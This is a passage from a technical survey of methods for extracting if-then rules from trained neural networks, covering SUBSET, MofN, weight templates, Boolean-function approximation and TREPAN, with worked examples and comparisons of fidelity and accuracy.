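# Extracting rules from neural networks: added data structures and exhaustive search

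## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the output is this". A network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and reading them reveals very little about why it accepts one case and rejects another. People can read, check and dispute a list of rules. The standard definition, which *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) quotes, requires a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Making the description easier to understand often makes it a less accurate approximation of the network.

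Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the subject to Gallant's connectionist expert systems of 1988, which used a neural network as their knowledge base and needed a way to explain their conclusions. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found at least 81 distinct methods. Most of these methods suit networks with few layers. Research slowed after the 1990s and picked up again with the recent interest in interpretability. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) takes first steps towards extracting rules from the attention layers of language models.

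### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through an activation function σ to get its output:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

The simplest activation function is the step (or Heaviside) function, which outputs 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. A step unit fires (outputs 1) when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed.

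Suppose a unit has four inputs a, b, c and d, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and fires when 2a + 2b + c − d exceeds 2.5. Its weights are 2, 2, 1 and −1, and its bias is −2.5. The inputs have 16 possible combinations, so a table can show the unit's whole behaviour.

| a | b | c | d | 2a + 2b + c − d | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
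| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

Six rows fire, and three rules account for all of them:

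- if a and b, the unit fires;
- if a and c and not d, the unit fires;
- if b and c and not d, the unit fires.

Step functions are hard to train because training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and a step has no slope to indicate that direction. Many networks therefore use the sigmoid, or logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a sigmoid, the example unit outputs about 0.62 when only b and c are true (the sum is 3, less the threshold of 2.5) and about 0.38 when only a is true. Since outputs can now fall between 0 and 1, someone has to decide which values count as firing. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, call this the network's decision procedure. A cut-off at 0.5 reproduces the table above. Where a network has one output unit per class, the procedure is usually to pick the class whose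 unit has the largest output.

Deeper networks often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. On the same two rows, a ReLU version of the example gives 0.5 and 0. A ReLU unit is active when its total is positive, and the activation pattern is the set of units that are active for a given input. For all inputs with the same activation pattern, the network computes a single linear function.

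The units of a neural network are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, the last gives the output, and each unit in the hidden layers between them takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The hidden layers make a network hard to interpret. Craven and Shavlik point out that a feature that matters to a person may correspond to a pattern across many hidden units, while each hidden unit plays a part in several such features.

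Layers also make it risky to treat every unit as either on or off. Suppose an output unit adds two hidden outputs and fires above 0.7. Two hidden units at 0.38 each make it fire, but rounding both to 0 keeps it from firing. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, acknowledges this loss of precision and avoids it by training with a much steeper sigmoid, which multiplies each unit's total input by more than 100 so that the curve is almost a step.

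### What counts as a rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a definition that covers nearly everything in the literature. Write N(x) for the output of a network N on an input x. A rule is a statement

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

in which φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ a condition on the output alone. The rule holds for N if the implication is true for every x, so a single input that meets φ and fails ψ is enough to refute it.

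Checking a rule for one unit is easy. To test "if a and b, the unit fires", we give the inputs it leaves out their least favourable values, with c false and d true. The sum is then 2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3, which is above 2.5, so the rule holds. Without b, the worst case falls to 1, so a alone does not guarantee firing. Craven and Shavlik use this test on a similar unit with five inputs, and they call a rule maximally general when removing any one of its conditions makes it false. All three rules of the example are maximally general. For a whole ReLU network, Wurm proves that checking a rule is co-NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

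Rules come in several forms. A propositional rule combines conditions on single inputs with "and", "or" and "not". The conditions may be true-or-false statements, as in the example, or intervals such as "x₁ lies between 1 and 2". An oblique rule allows conditions on weighted sums, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, so its boundaries can slant relative to the axes. An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions are true (some definitions also allow "exactly M" and "at most M"). In Wurm's formulation, propositional rules are a special case of oblique rules, which are a special case of M-of-N rules.

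The form of a rule matters a good deal to its reader. The example unit can be described in one line as either an oblique rule or an M-of-N rule. As an oblique rule, it fires if 2a + 2b + c − d exceeds 2.5. This is exact, but the reader learns nothing new from it. The M-of-N rule is more useful, since it states that the unit fires when at least two of these conditions hold: a; b; c without d.

Rules that count how many conditions hold can be much more compact. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer trained a network on one of the MONK's problems, a set of three artificial tests for learning algorithms. The target was "exactly two of the six attributes have their first value". The extracted rules expressed this as "at least 2 but not 3" of the six. Writing the same concept as plain conjunctions takes 15 rules with six conditions each.

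A network whose inputs and outputs take only finitely many values always has an exact set of rules because, as Craven and Shavlik point out, one can in the worst case write a rule for each possible input. For real-valued outputs, Wurm shows that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can completely determine the output of a ReLU network only if that output is constant. Wherever the output varies, one can shift it slightly inside a small box of inputs without breaking any rule. Extracted rules therefore usually conclude with a class or a range of outputs.

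### Fidelity, accuracy and size

An ideal rule set, in Wurm's account, would always be correct, would settle the output for every input, would be small, and would come from an efficient algorithm. Few rule sets manage all of this, so researchers measure how far short they fall. Zhou takes the prevailing measures from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Let X be a set of test inputs, f_N(x) the network's answer, f_R(x) the answer the rules give, and h(x) the right answer. Then

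fidelity = share of x in X for which f_R(x) = f_N(x)

accuracy = share of x in X for which f_R(x) = h(x)

Fidelity measures how often the rules agree with the network, while accuracy measures how often they give the correct answer. Suppose a hospital uses the example unit to select patients for a treatment that is right exactly when symptoms a and b are both present. The three rules agree with the unit on all 16 combinations, so their fidelity is 100%. Their accuracy is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, because they, like the unit, wrongly select the patient with only a and c and the patient with only b and c.

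Deleting the second and third rules, and answering "does not fire" wherever the first does not apply, raises accuracy to 100% but lowers fidelity to 87.5%. Where the network errs, the rules must either copy the error or depart from the network, which Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He advises ignoring fidelity if the aim is a good, readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy if the aim is to know how the network behaves. The second aim is what makes extraction hard. It is also the more urgent one in the hospital, because an auditor who saw only the shorter, more accurate rule would not learn about the two kinds of patient whom the unit wrongly selects.

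The same thing happens with trained networks. The third MONK's problem has deliberate errors in its training data. On its 432 test patterns, Alexander and Mozer's network and the rules extracted from it both scored 97.2%. We would expect equal scores from faithful rules, but they do not prove that the rules and the network made the same mistakes. On a set of congressional voting records, the rules scored 95.9% and the network 95.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least one record.

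A fidelity figure also means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. If the hospital's test records contain neither of the two troublesome kinds of patient, the single rule "a and b" scores 100% for fidelity too.

The 1995 framework has two further measures, comprehensibility and consistency. Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule; the example has three rules with eight conditions between them. Consistency means that rules from different training runs classify the test cases alike. (Wurm uses the same word for rules that do not contradict each other.) The time and memory required for extraction are properties of the method and need to be described separately.

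### Two routes, and whether there is a third

One way to find the three rules is by enumeration, which means evaluating the unit on all 16 rows, keeping the six on which it fires, and merging rows that differ only in inputs that don't affect the result. The four rows with a and b true merge into the first rule. The row with only a and c true merges with the row where b is also true to give the second rule, and the third arises in the same way. Enumeration gives exact rules and adds nothing to the network except the list of results. It takes 16 evaluations here, and that number doubles with every further binary input. One can also enumerate other things, such as the combinations of a single unit's inputs or the activation patterns of a ReLU network.

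The other approach is to build a second structure alongside the network and read the rules from it. The most common choice is a decision tree. One tree for the example tests a, then b, and then, if only one of them is true, c and d. It has eight leaves, three of which are labeled "fires", and needs at most four tests for any input. Its second path is "a and not b and c and not d", which includes a "not b" that the unit does not require. A tree fitted to a sample of the unit's outputs also depends on that sample. If the sample omits the rows where only a and c, or only b and c, are true, the fitted tree may well reduce to "a and b".

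The standard classification of methods comes from Andrews and colleagues, who compared them on five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation the algorithm needs, its portability between kinds of network, and its "translucency", or how much it uses the network's internals. Later surveys mostly classify methods by translucency. Decompositional methods use the weights or activations of individual units, extract rules for each unit and combine them. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) added a fourth class, compositional, mainly for methods that extract automata from recurrent networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) still divides the field into pedagogical and decompositional methods.

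The labels are not always applied consistently. Zhou classifies Validity Interval Analysis, which passes ranges of values through the network's layers, as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic. Al Iqbal's method, which fits a decision tree to every unit, is called eclectic, but the review classifies CRED, an earlier method that does much the same, as decompositional.

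El Mekkaoui and colleagues also propose a division by technique, and it comes closer to the two routes. "Explore and test" methods search through candidate rules and test them against the network, and "induced models" methods fit a simpler model and take the rules from it. Each contains methods of all three translucency classes:

| | Search through candidate rules | Fit a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | G-REX: a genetic algorithm guides the search | TREPAN: a decision tree fitted to the network's answers |
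| Decompositional | Subset: a search for sets of inputs that make a unit fire | CRED: decision trees fitted to hidden and output units |
| Eclectic | Validity Interval Analysis: candidate rules tested by passing ranges through the layers | RE-RX: a decision tree fitted after pruning the network |

Knowing whether a method looks inside the network therefore does not settle whether it searches or builds.

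This suggests a stronger claim, that any method of extracting rules must either add a data structure or search exhaustively. The finished list of rules can't count as an added structure, because every method produces one and the claim would be trivially true. A counterexample would be a method that extracts rules without adding a structure or going through every case of some kind.

Many of the searches in the review are heuristic or random and stop long before they have tried everything, so they may miss rules. The review also covers attribution methods, which score the influence of each input. One of them, the causal index, multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. The sign of the total supports a rule such as "if x₂ is large, the output is large". This method needs no surrogate model or table of inputs, but the rule is vague and isn't guaranteed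 to hold.

A more serious challenge to the claim comes from networks whose weights already encode a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks based on Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When every unit meets a certain condition, the formula is an exact reading of the network; otherwise it is an approximation with a measurable bound. The paper says that extraction after training, by contrast, brings an "irreducible fidelity gap". That is too strong as a general statement, because the three rules of the example unit came from a finished unit and match it on all 16 rows. But where the condition holds, exact reading appears to need neither a surrogate nor a search, so the claim must be restricted to networks that nobody designed to be read.

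## Searching the combinations of a single unit's inputs (1988–2000)

The earliest extraction programs searched a trained network one unit at a time for combinations of inputs that guarantee the unit fires. For 0/1 inputs, a complete search is exact, but each extra input doubles the computation, so most of the work up to 2000 went into shortening the search.

### Explaining one case at a time

*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes an expert system called MACIE (matrix controlled inference engine). Its knowledge base is a network, stored as a matrix of whole-number weights. MACIE justifies its conclusions to the user with if-then rules, although the matrix contains none. It can reach a conclusion early if the inputs still unknown could not change the outcome.

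In a small example of Gallant's, the system chooses among three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3. Each of the three inputs counts as +1 when true and −1 when false, and the system picks the conclusion with the largest total.

| | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Total so far, with V2 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7, and the two unknown inputs can narrow that lead by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so the system rules out G2. It then asks the user about V3 and concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if V3 is false, regardless of V1. The known inputs that determined the conclusion can serve as the condition of a rule, such as "if V2 and not V3, then G3".

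This takes a few additions, and the rule is exact. The method needs neither a second model nor an exhaustive search, but it explains only the current case. Gallant's larger example diagnoses faults in an imaginary lemonade factory from eight unreliable readings. Each reading can be true, false or missing, so the user might start from any of 3⁸ = 6,561 states of information. Gallant compared drawing up a decision tree for all of them to cleaning the Augean stables. The early programs used search to build a complete set of rules, which has to cover all the cases that nobody has asked about yet.

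### The SUBSET search

Saito and Nakano (1988), in *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model*, trained a diagnostic network on 300 patients and compared the knowledge they extracted from it with that of doctors. Their rules linked inputs directly to outputs, because the hidden units had no names, and each rule could have at most four conditions. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that even with this limit, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

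*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) tests the KT algorithm on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. The algorithm handles networks with one or several layers and finds both confirming rules, whose conditions guarantee a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, whose conditions exclude it. The example unit from the introduction, which fires when 2a + 2b + c − d exceeds 2.5, has three confirming rules. It also has five disconfirming rules: the unit stays off if a and b are both false, if either a or b is false and c is also false, or if either a or b is false and d is true.

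The signs of the weights make the search smaller. An input with a positive weight can only help the unit fire, so a confirming rule never needs that input to be false. Likewise, it never needs an input with a negative weight to be true. Each input is then either in the rule or out of it, which leaves 2^k candidate rules for k inputs instead of 3^k.

Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of this kind of search, called SUBSET, to compare with a method they preferred. It assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1. Without the limits they later imposed, it runs as follows:

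1. Among the inputs with positive weights, find every set whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
2. For each of these sets, work out the margin by which the sum exceeds the threshold.
3. Among the inputs with negative weights, find the smallest sets that would cancel the margin.
4. Write a rule: the unit fires if every input in the positive set is true and each cancelling set has at least one false input.
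5. Delete any rule that a more general rule already covers.

In the example, no single input passes the threshold, since a and b each contribute only 2. Four larger sets do.

| Positive set | Sum | Margin | Does d cancel it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 1.5 | no | if a and b |
| a, c | 3 | 0.5 | yes | if a and c and not d |
| b, c | 3 | 0.5 | yes | if b and c and not d |
| a, b, c | 5 | 2.5 | no | covered by "if a and b" |

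Enumerating all 16 rows gave the same three rules. But the search can't stop at the smallest positive sets. For example, if a unit fires when a + b − c exceeds 0.5, the sets {a} and {b} give "a and not c" and "b and not c", but only the larger set {a, b} gives "a and b", which holds whatever c is.

The search time depends on the first and third steps. A unit with p positive and n negative weights has 2^p positive sets, and for each of them the search may have to go through 2^n negative sets. A unit with k inputs therefore has up to 2^p × 2^n = 2^k combinations to search.

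| Inputs (k) | Combinations (2^k) | Rules needed for "at least half are true" | Sets of at most four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 385 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 6,195 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 251,175 |

A search that checks a million combinations a second takes about one second for 20 inputs and about 36 years for 50. A more efficient search would not always help. If a unit has equal weights and fires when at least half of its inputs are true, every choice of half the inputs is a separate rule, and writing the rules down takes almost as long as the search. An extraction method then has to leave some rules out or use a more compact kind of rule.

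Saito and Nakano's limit of four conditions leaves out some rules. Towell and Shavlik objected that a limit that suits one task may not suit another, and that the lowest safe limit for one of their own tasks could require considering more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of sets instead, which gave about 300 rules per network. Either limit makes the result less exact, because the search can miss a positive set, which leaves out a rule, or a cancelling set, which produces a false rule.

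### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's rules often repeated an M-of-N pattern, in which at least M of N conditions must be true. In one small case, SUBSET produced four separate rules that together required at least three of the four conditions B, C, D and not E. Their preferred method, MofN, searches for M-of-N rules directly.

MofN works on knowledge-based networks, which start out as a set of rules. A program called KBANN turns each condition and conclusion in the rules into a unit. It gives large weights to the connections that the rules mention and small weights to others that might turn out to matter. Ordinary training then corrects the weights, and MofN turns the result back into rules in six steps:

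1. Group each unit's inputs by weight, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that can never change whether the unit fires, and groups that make no difference on any training example.
4. Retrain the thresholds, keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write one rule per unit, stating that the weighted count of true conditions exceeds the threshold.
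6. Where possible, replace the weighted count by plain M-of-N rules.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with weight 6.1, four with weight 1.1 and a threshold of 11. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2. The light inputs therefore never matter, and the unit fires when at least two of the three heavy ones are true. Grouping inputs of equal weight reduces the search from 2⁷ = 128 combinations to 4 × 5 = 20, because only the number of true inputs in each group has to be considered.

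On the running example, MofN groups a and b and leaves c and d separate. It produces two rules where SUBSET needs three. The unit fires if both a and b are true, or if one of them is true along with c and not d. These rules are exact only because a and b have the same weight. If a had weight 2.1, b had weight 1.9, c had weight 1 and the threshold were 2.95, a and c together would make the unit fire (2.1 + 1 = 3.1), but b and c would not (1.9 + 1 = 2.9). MofN would average the weights of a and b to 2 and treat both pairs alike, and retraining the threshold could not separate them.

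Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two tasks involving DNA. The first was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. They used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long, and took 14 starting rules from the biological literature. Those rules rejected all 106 sequences. The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA when making proteins. It had 1,000 examples and 21 starting rules, which classified 61% correctly. For each task, the researchers split the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, until each part had been used for testing. They repeated this procedure ten times.

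On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's and than those of three methods that used no neural network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks themselves. On splice junctions, MofN did about as well as the networks and as C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, while SUBSET did much worse. SUBSET's rule sets were also much larger. For promoters, it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, while a typical MofN rule set had nine rules. For splice junctions, SUBSET produced 364 rules with 1,072 conditions.

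On the training examples, MofN's rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. But when the network was wrong, MofN's rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Someone using the rules to find the network's errors would therefore miss most of them.

Towell and Shavlik think the rules avoid the network's errors because extraction removes small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. Their tests on two of the MONK's problems support this. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, MofN's rules classified every possible case correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed.

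It is also debatable how readable the rules are. Five of the nine promoter rules are weighted sums. One, for example, applies when 3.8 times the number of matches with one DNA pattern, plus or minus similar terms for two others, exceeds 10. Alexander and Mozer doubted that such rules were "completely symbolic". Still, the rules are much easier to read than the 3,000 connections they came from. They also showed that the network had learned to ignore the starting rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which suggests that those starting rules matter less than the biological literature had supposed.

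MofN assumes that a unit's weights fall into a few groups and that training leaves each unit with roughly its original meaning. Both assumptions are more likely to hold if the network is initially built from rules. Towell and Shavlik themselves say that the method requires a network that was comprehensible to begin with.

### Comparing a unit with ideal weights

Alexander and Mozer needed no starting rules. They worked out the weights a unit would have if it computed a particular M-of-N rule perfectly, and called these weights a template. They then chose the rule whose template was closest to the unit's actual weights.

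If true counts as +1 and false as −1, the template for an M-of-N rule gives each of the N listed conditions a weight of p, or −p if the rule negates it. All other weights are 0, and the bias is (1 + N − 2M)p. A simple formula gives the value of p that brings the template closest to the real weights.

A unit with k inputs has 2k·3^(k−1) possible M-of-N rules, which is 393,660 for 10 inputs and over 46 billion for 20, but very few need checking. For given values of M and N, the closest template always uses the unit's N largest weights by absolute value and copies their signs. The best match must also have a bias with the same sign as the unit's, which removes about half of the remaining templates and leaves 30 for 10 inputs and 110 for 20.

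These counts hold only when inputs are −1 or +1. With inputs of 0 and 1, the template's bias also depends on how many conditions are negated. Choosing a different set of inputs can then change the bias as well as the weights, so the N largest weights may not give the best match, and the search needs many more templates.

In −1/+1 form, the example unit has weights of 1, 1, ½ and −½ and a bias of −½. Four templates have a negative bias.

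| Rule | Squared distance from the unit |
|---|---|
| both of a, b | 0.67 |
| all of a, b, c | 1.00 |
| at least 3 of a, b, c, not d | 0.30 |
| all of a, b, c, not d | 1.19 |

The winning rule, "at least 3 of a, b, c and not d", agrees with the unit on 15 of the 16 rows. When a, b and d are true and c is false, the unit fires but the rule doesn't. Templates are based on the assumption that the weights that matter are all about the same size, but here a and b count twice as much as c and d. Alexander and Mozer also offer templates for M-of-N rules with extra conditions joined by "and" or "or", 150 of them for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20, but none of these fits the example exactly either.

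On the promoter task, the method reduced the whole network to one rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 particular nucleotides to be in place. This rule classified 87.6% of test sequences correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network. According to Alexander and Mozer, Towell and Shavlik had reported 93–96% on the same task, using longer and more numerical rules.

### Finding the nearest Boolean function

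A Boolean function gives a true-or-false answer for every combination of true-or-false inputs. Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, replaced each unit with the Boolean function closest to its outputs. For a sigmoid unit with k inputs, this means rounding the output for each input combination to 0 or 1, which takes 2^k steps.

A faster version, which Tsukimoto developed further in 2000, tests short conjunctions directly and keeps those that make the unit fire even when the other inputs take their least favourable values. With at most three conditions per rule, a unit with 50 inputs has only 20,875 sets of inputs to test. In the running example, this limit finds all three rules, while a limit of two finds only "a and b", which matches the unit's output on 14 of the 16 rows.

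Limiting the length of rules relies on a few large weights deciding the outcome. If a unit has 20 equal weights and fires when at least ten inputs are true, its shortest rule has ten conditions, so a search limited to three conditions finds nothing.

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, look first for two patterns that are easy to recognise. One is a chain, in which the input with the largest weight settles the answer by itself in one of its two states, and otherwise the next input gets its turn. (Biologists call these nested canalyzing functions.) The other is an M-of-N rule over all the inputs. Their algorithm first makes all the weights positive by replacing inputs with their negations where necessary, and sorts them from largest to smallest. It then proceeds as follows:

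- If the largest weight reaches the threshold alone, that input joins the rest of the rule with "or".
- If the other weights can't reach the threshold without it, it joins the rest with "and".
- If neither holds, the unit is not a chain, and the algorithm tests for an M-of-N rule. One exists if, for some M, the smallest M weights reach the threshold and the largest M − 1 do not.
- If that fails too, the algorithm splits the unit into two smaller ones, one with the first input true and one with it false, and starts again on each.

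In the example, the algorithm must find when 2a + 2b + c + (not d) is at least 4. The unit is neither a chain nor an M-of-N rule over its four inputs, so the algorithm splits on a. Both halves are chains, so this one split gives an exact answer. If a is true, the unit fires when b is true or when c is true and d is false. If a is false, it fires when b and c are true and d is false.

For units that fit one of the two patterns, the method is exact and takes polynomial time. It neither adds a data structure nor searches exhaustively, so these units are an exception, though a small one, to the claim that extraction must do one or the other. Liu and colleagues bound the number of chains and the number of functions a step unit can compute. For 20 inputs, their bounds imply that fewer than one in 10²⁴ of those functions is a chain.

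Other units may need up to 2^k steps, even if they differ only slightly from those that need fewer. For example, a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 fires when at least three of its first six inputs are true. The seventh input never affects the result, but it prevents the algorithm from recognising this pattern, so the output is a formula several lines long.

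Trained units may not be typical of all possible units, so Liu and colleagues also tried real data. They worked through each network layer by layer and allowed at most three conditions in a conjunction. On 5,644 mushrooms, networks of three designs all gave the same rule: a mushroom is edible if its spore print is not green and it smells of almond, anise or nothing. This rule is right for 99.7% of the mushrooms, compared with 94.5% for Tsukimoto's rule, which uses gill size instead of spore colour.

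The researchers measured the accuracy of the rules but not how often their predictions matched the networks'. A decision-tree program that used no network found a rule based on smell alone that was 98.7% accurate, so high accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a rule describes the network. The simplicity of the rule also depended on when training stopped, since the same procedure gave a rule with more than 20 conditions after much longer training.

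The costs of these methods, for a single unit with k inputs, compare as follows.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET without limits | nothing | all sets of inputs | up to 2^k | all rules found | yes, for 0/1 inputs |
| Rules of at most r conditions | nothing | sets of up to r inputs | about k^r | all rules found | no, misses longer rules |
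| MofN | a simplified copy of the network | counts of true inputs per group; training examples | roughly k³, plus retraining | the grouped weights | no |
| Weight templates | ideal weights to compare with | values of M and N | about k²/4 comparisons | one template at a time | only if the unit fits a template |
| Chain and M-of-N tests with splitting | nothing | cases created by splitting | polynomial for the two patterns, otherwise up to 2^k | the resulting formula | yes, for 0/1 inputs |

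### Concepts spread over many units

All these methods except Saito and Nakano's produce rules for individual units, so a rule for the output may read "if at least three of H1 to H5 fire", where H1 to H5 are hidden units. Such a rule explains very little unless the hidden units stand for something recognisable. Units in knowledge-based networks start with names, but training can make those names wrong. When the starting rules lack a concept that the task requires, training adapts existing units to express it, and Towell and Shavlik report that this often changes the units' meaning considerably.

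Substituting each hidden unit's own rules for it removes the hidden units from the rules, but it can produce a very large number of conjunctions. If each of the five units has 20 rules, there are ten ways to choose three units and 20³ = 8,000 ways to combine their rules, giving 80,000 conjunctions before any simplification. Liu and colleagues had the same problem and limited the length of their rules partly for this reason.

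Substitution also treats every hidden unit as either on or off, which loses precision, as described earlier. Alexander and Mozer dealt with this on one problem by penalising in-between values during training, and on another by retraining the output units after extracting rules for the hidden ones. In both cases, the rules describe a network adapted to make extraction easier.

Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, concluded that translating units into rules works well only with few connections and on-or-off activations, and does not suit arbitrary trained networks. Craven (1996) developed TREPAN, which avoids this problem by ignoring individual units and fitting a decision tree to the whole network's outputs.

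## Fitting trees, intervals and extra subnetworks to a trained network (1994–2001)

From 1994, researchers tried to avoid long searches through each unit's inputs and to avoid producing rules about meaningless hidden units. They fitted a decision tree to the network's answers, used intervals to bound its units' activations, or used a small extra network to stand in for part of it. These methods could handle larger networks, but only the intervals can guarantee that a rule holds.

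### TREPAN

A decision tree has a test at each branching point, or node, and an answer at each end, or leaf. The example unit from the introduction fires when 2a + 2b + c − d exceeds 2.5. If each test looks at a single input, this tree describes the unit exactly, with seven tests and eight leaves:

```
a?
├─ yes: b?
│   ├─ yes: fires
│   └─ no: c?
│       ├─ yes: d?
│       │   ├─ yes: does not fire
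│       │   └─ no: fires
│       └─ no: does not fire
└─ no: b?
    ├─ yes: c?
    │   ├─ yes: d?
    │   │   ├─ yes: does not fire
    │   │   └─ no: fires
    │   └─ no: does not fire
    └─ no: does not fire
```

Programs such as C4.5 learn decision trees from labelled examples. At each node they choose the test that best separates the classes, then send each example down the matching branch. Few examples reach the lower nodes, so the programs often choose poor tests there.

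Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, overcame this shortage with TREPAN, which uses the network as an oracle. TREPAN generates as many new inputs as it needs and labels them with the network's outputs. It relabels the training examples in the same way, because the aim is to describe the network, including its mistakes. Since it doesn't use the weights, it works on networks of any design and on most other kinds of classifier.

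The invented inputs should resemble real ones. For a feature with a few possible values, TREPAN records how often each value occurs in the training data. For a numerical feature, it replaces each of the m training values with a bell curve of width 1/√m and averages the curves. It then draws a value for each feature separately, within the limits set by the tests higher up the tree. Drawing the values separately ignores connections between features. To recover some of these connections, TREPAN estimates new distributions at a lower node if the training examples there differ significantly from those above.

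Each test in the tree can be an M-of-N condition. TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature and adds one condition at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It keeps the two best candidates at each step and rejects additions that barely change how the test divides the inputs. The measure of quality is information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer:

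gain = H(p) − Σ (share of inputs in branch i) × H(pᵢ)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of inputs at the node that make the unit fire, and pᵢ is the same share within branch i. If all 16 inputs of the example unit are equally common, the search runs as follows.

| Test | Rows that pass | Rows that pass and fire | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 5 | 0.21 |
| both a and b | 4 | 4 | 0.47 |
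| at least 2 of a, b, c | 8 | 6 | 0.55 |
| at least 3 of a, b, c, not d | 5 | 5 | 0.65 |

Most tree programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always expands the leaf where it has the most fidelity to gain, which is the leaf N with the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach(N) is the share of all inputs that arrive at N. In the example, 11 of the 16 rows fail the first test, and "does not fire" is wrong for one of them, so f is 11/16 × 1/11 = 1/16. The other leaf makes no errors. TREPAN therefore expands the "no" branch and ends up with three tests instead of seven:

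```
at least 3 of a, b, c, not d?
├─ yes: fires
└─ no: a?
    ├─ yes: b?
    │   ├─ yes: fires
    │   └─ no: does not fire
    └─ no: does not fire
```

TREPAN doesn't allow a feature to appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path. Without this restriction, finding an input that passes all the tests above a node could be a very hard search problem. Even with it, the sampling is slightly inaccurate. To satisfy an M-of-N test, TREPAN picks conditions at random, in proportion to their probability, until enough of them hold. Craven believed that this gives the correct distribution, but his own worked example suggests otherwise. In that example, a node requires that x₁ < 0.6, x₂ is true, or both, where x₁ is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1 and x₂ is true half the time. The procedure makes x₂ true in 80% of draws, but the correct share is 75%.

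A node stays a leaf if all the inputs sampled there get the same answer from the network and there are enough of them. To be confident that at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs reaching the node belong to one class, TREPAN needs

z²(1 − ε)/ε

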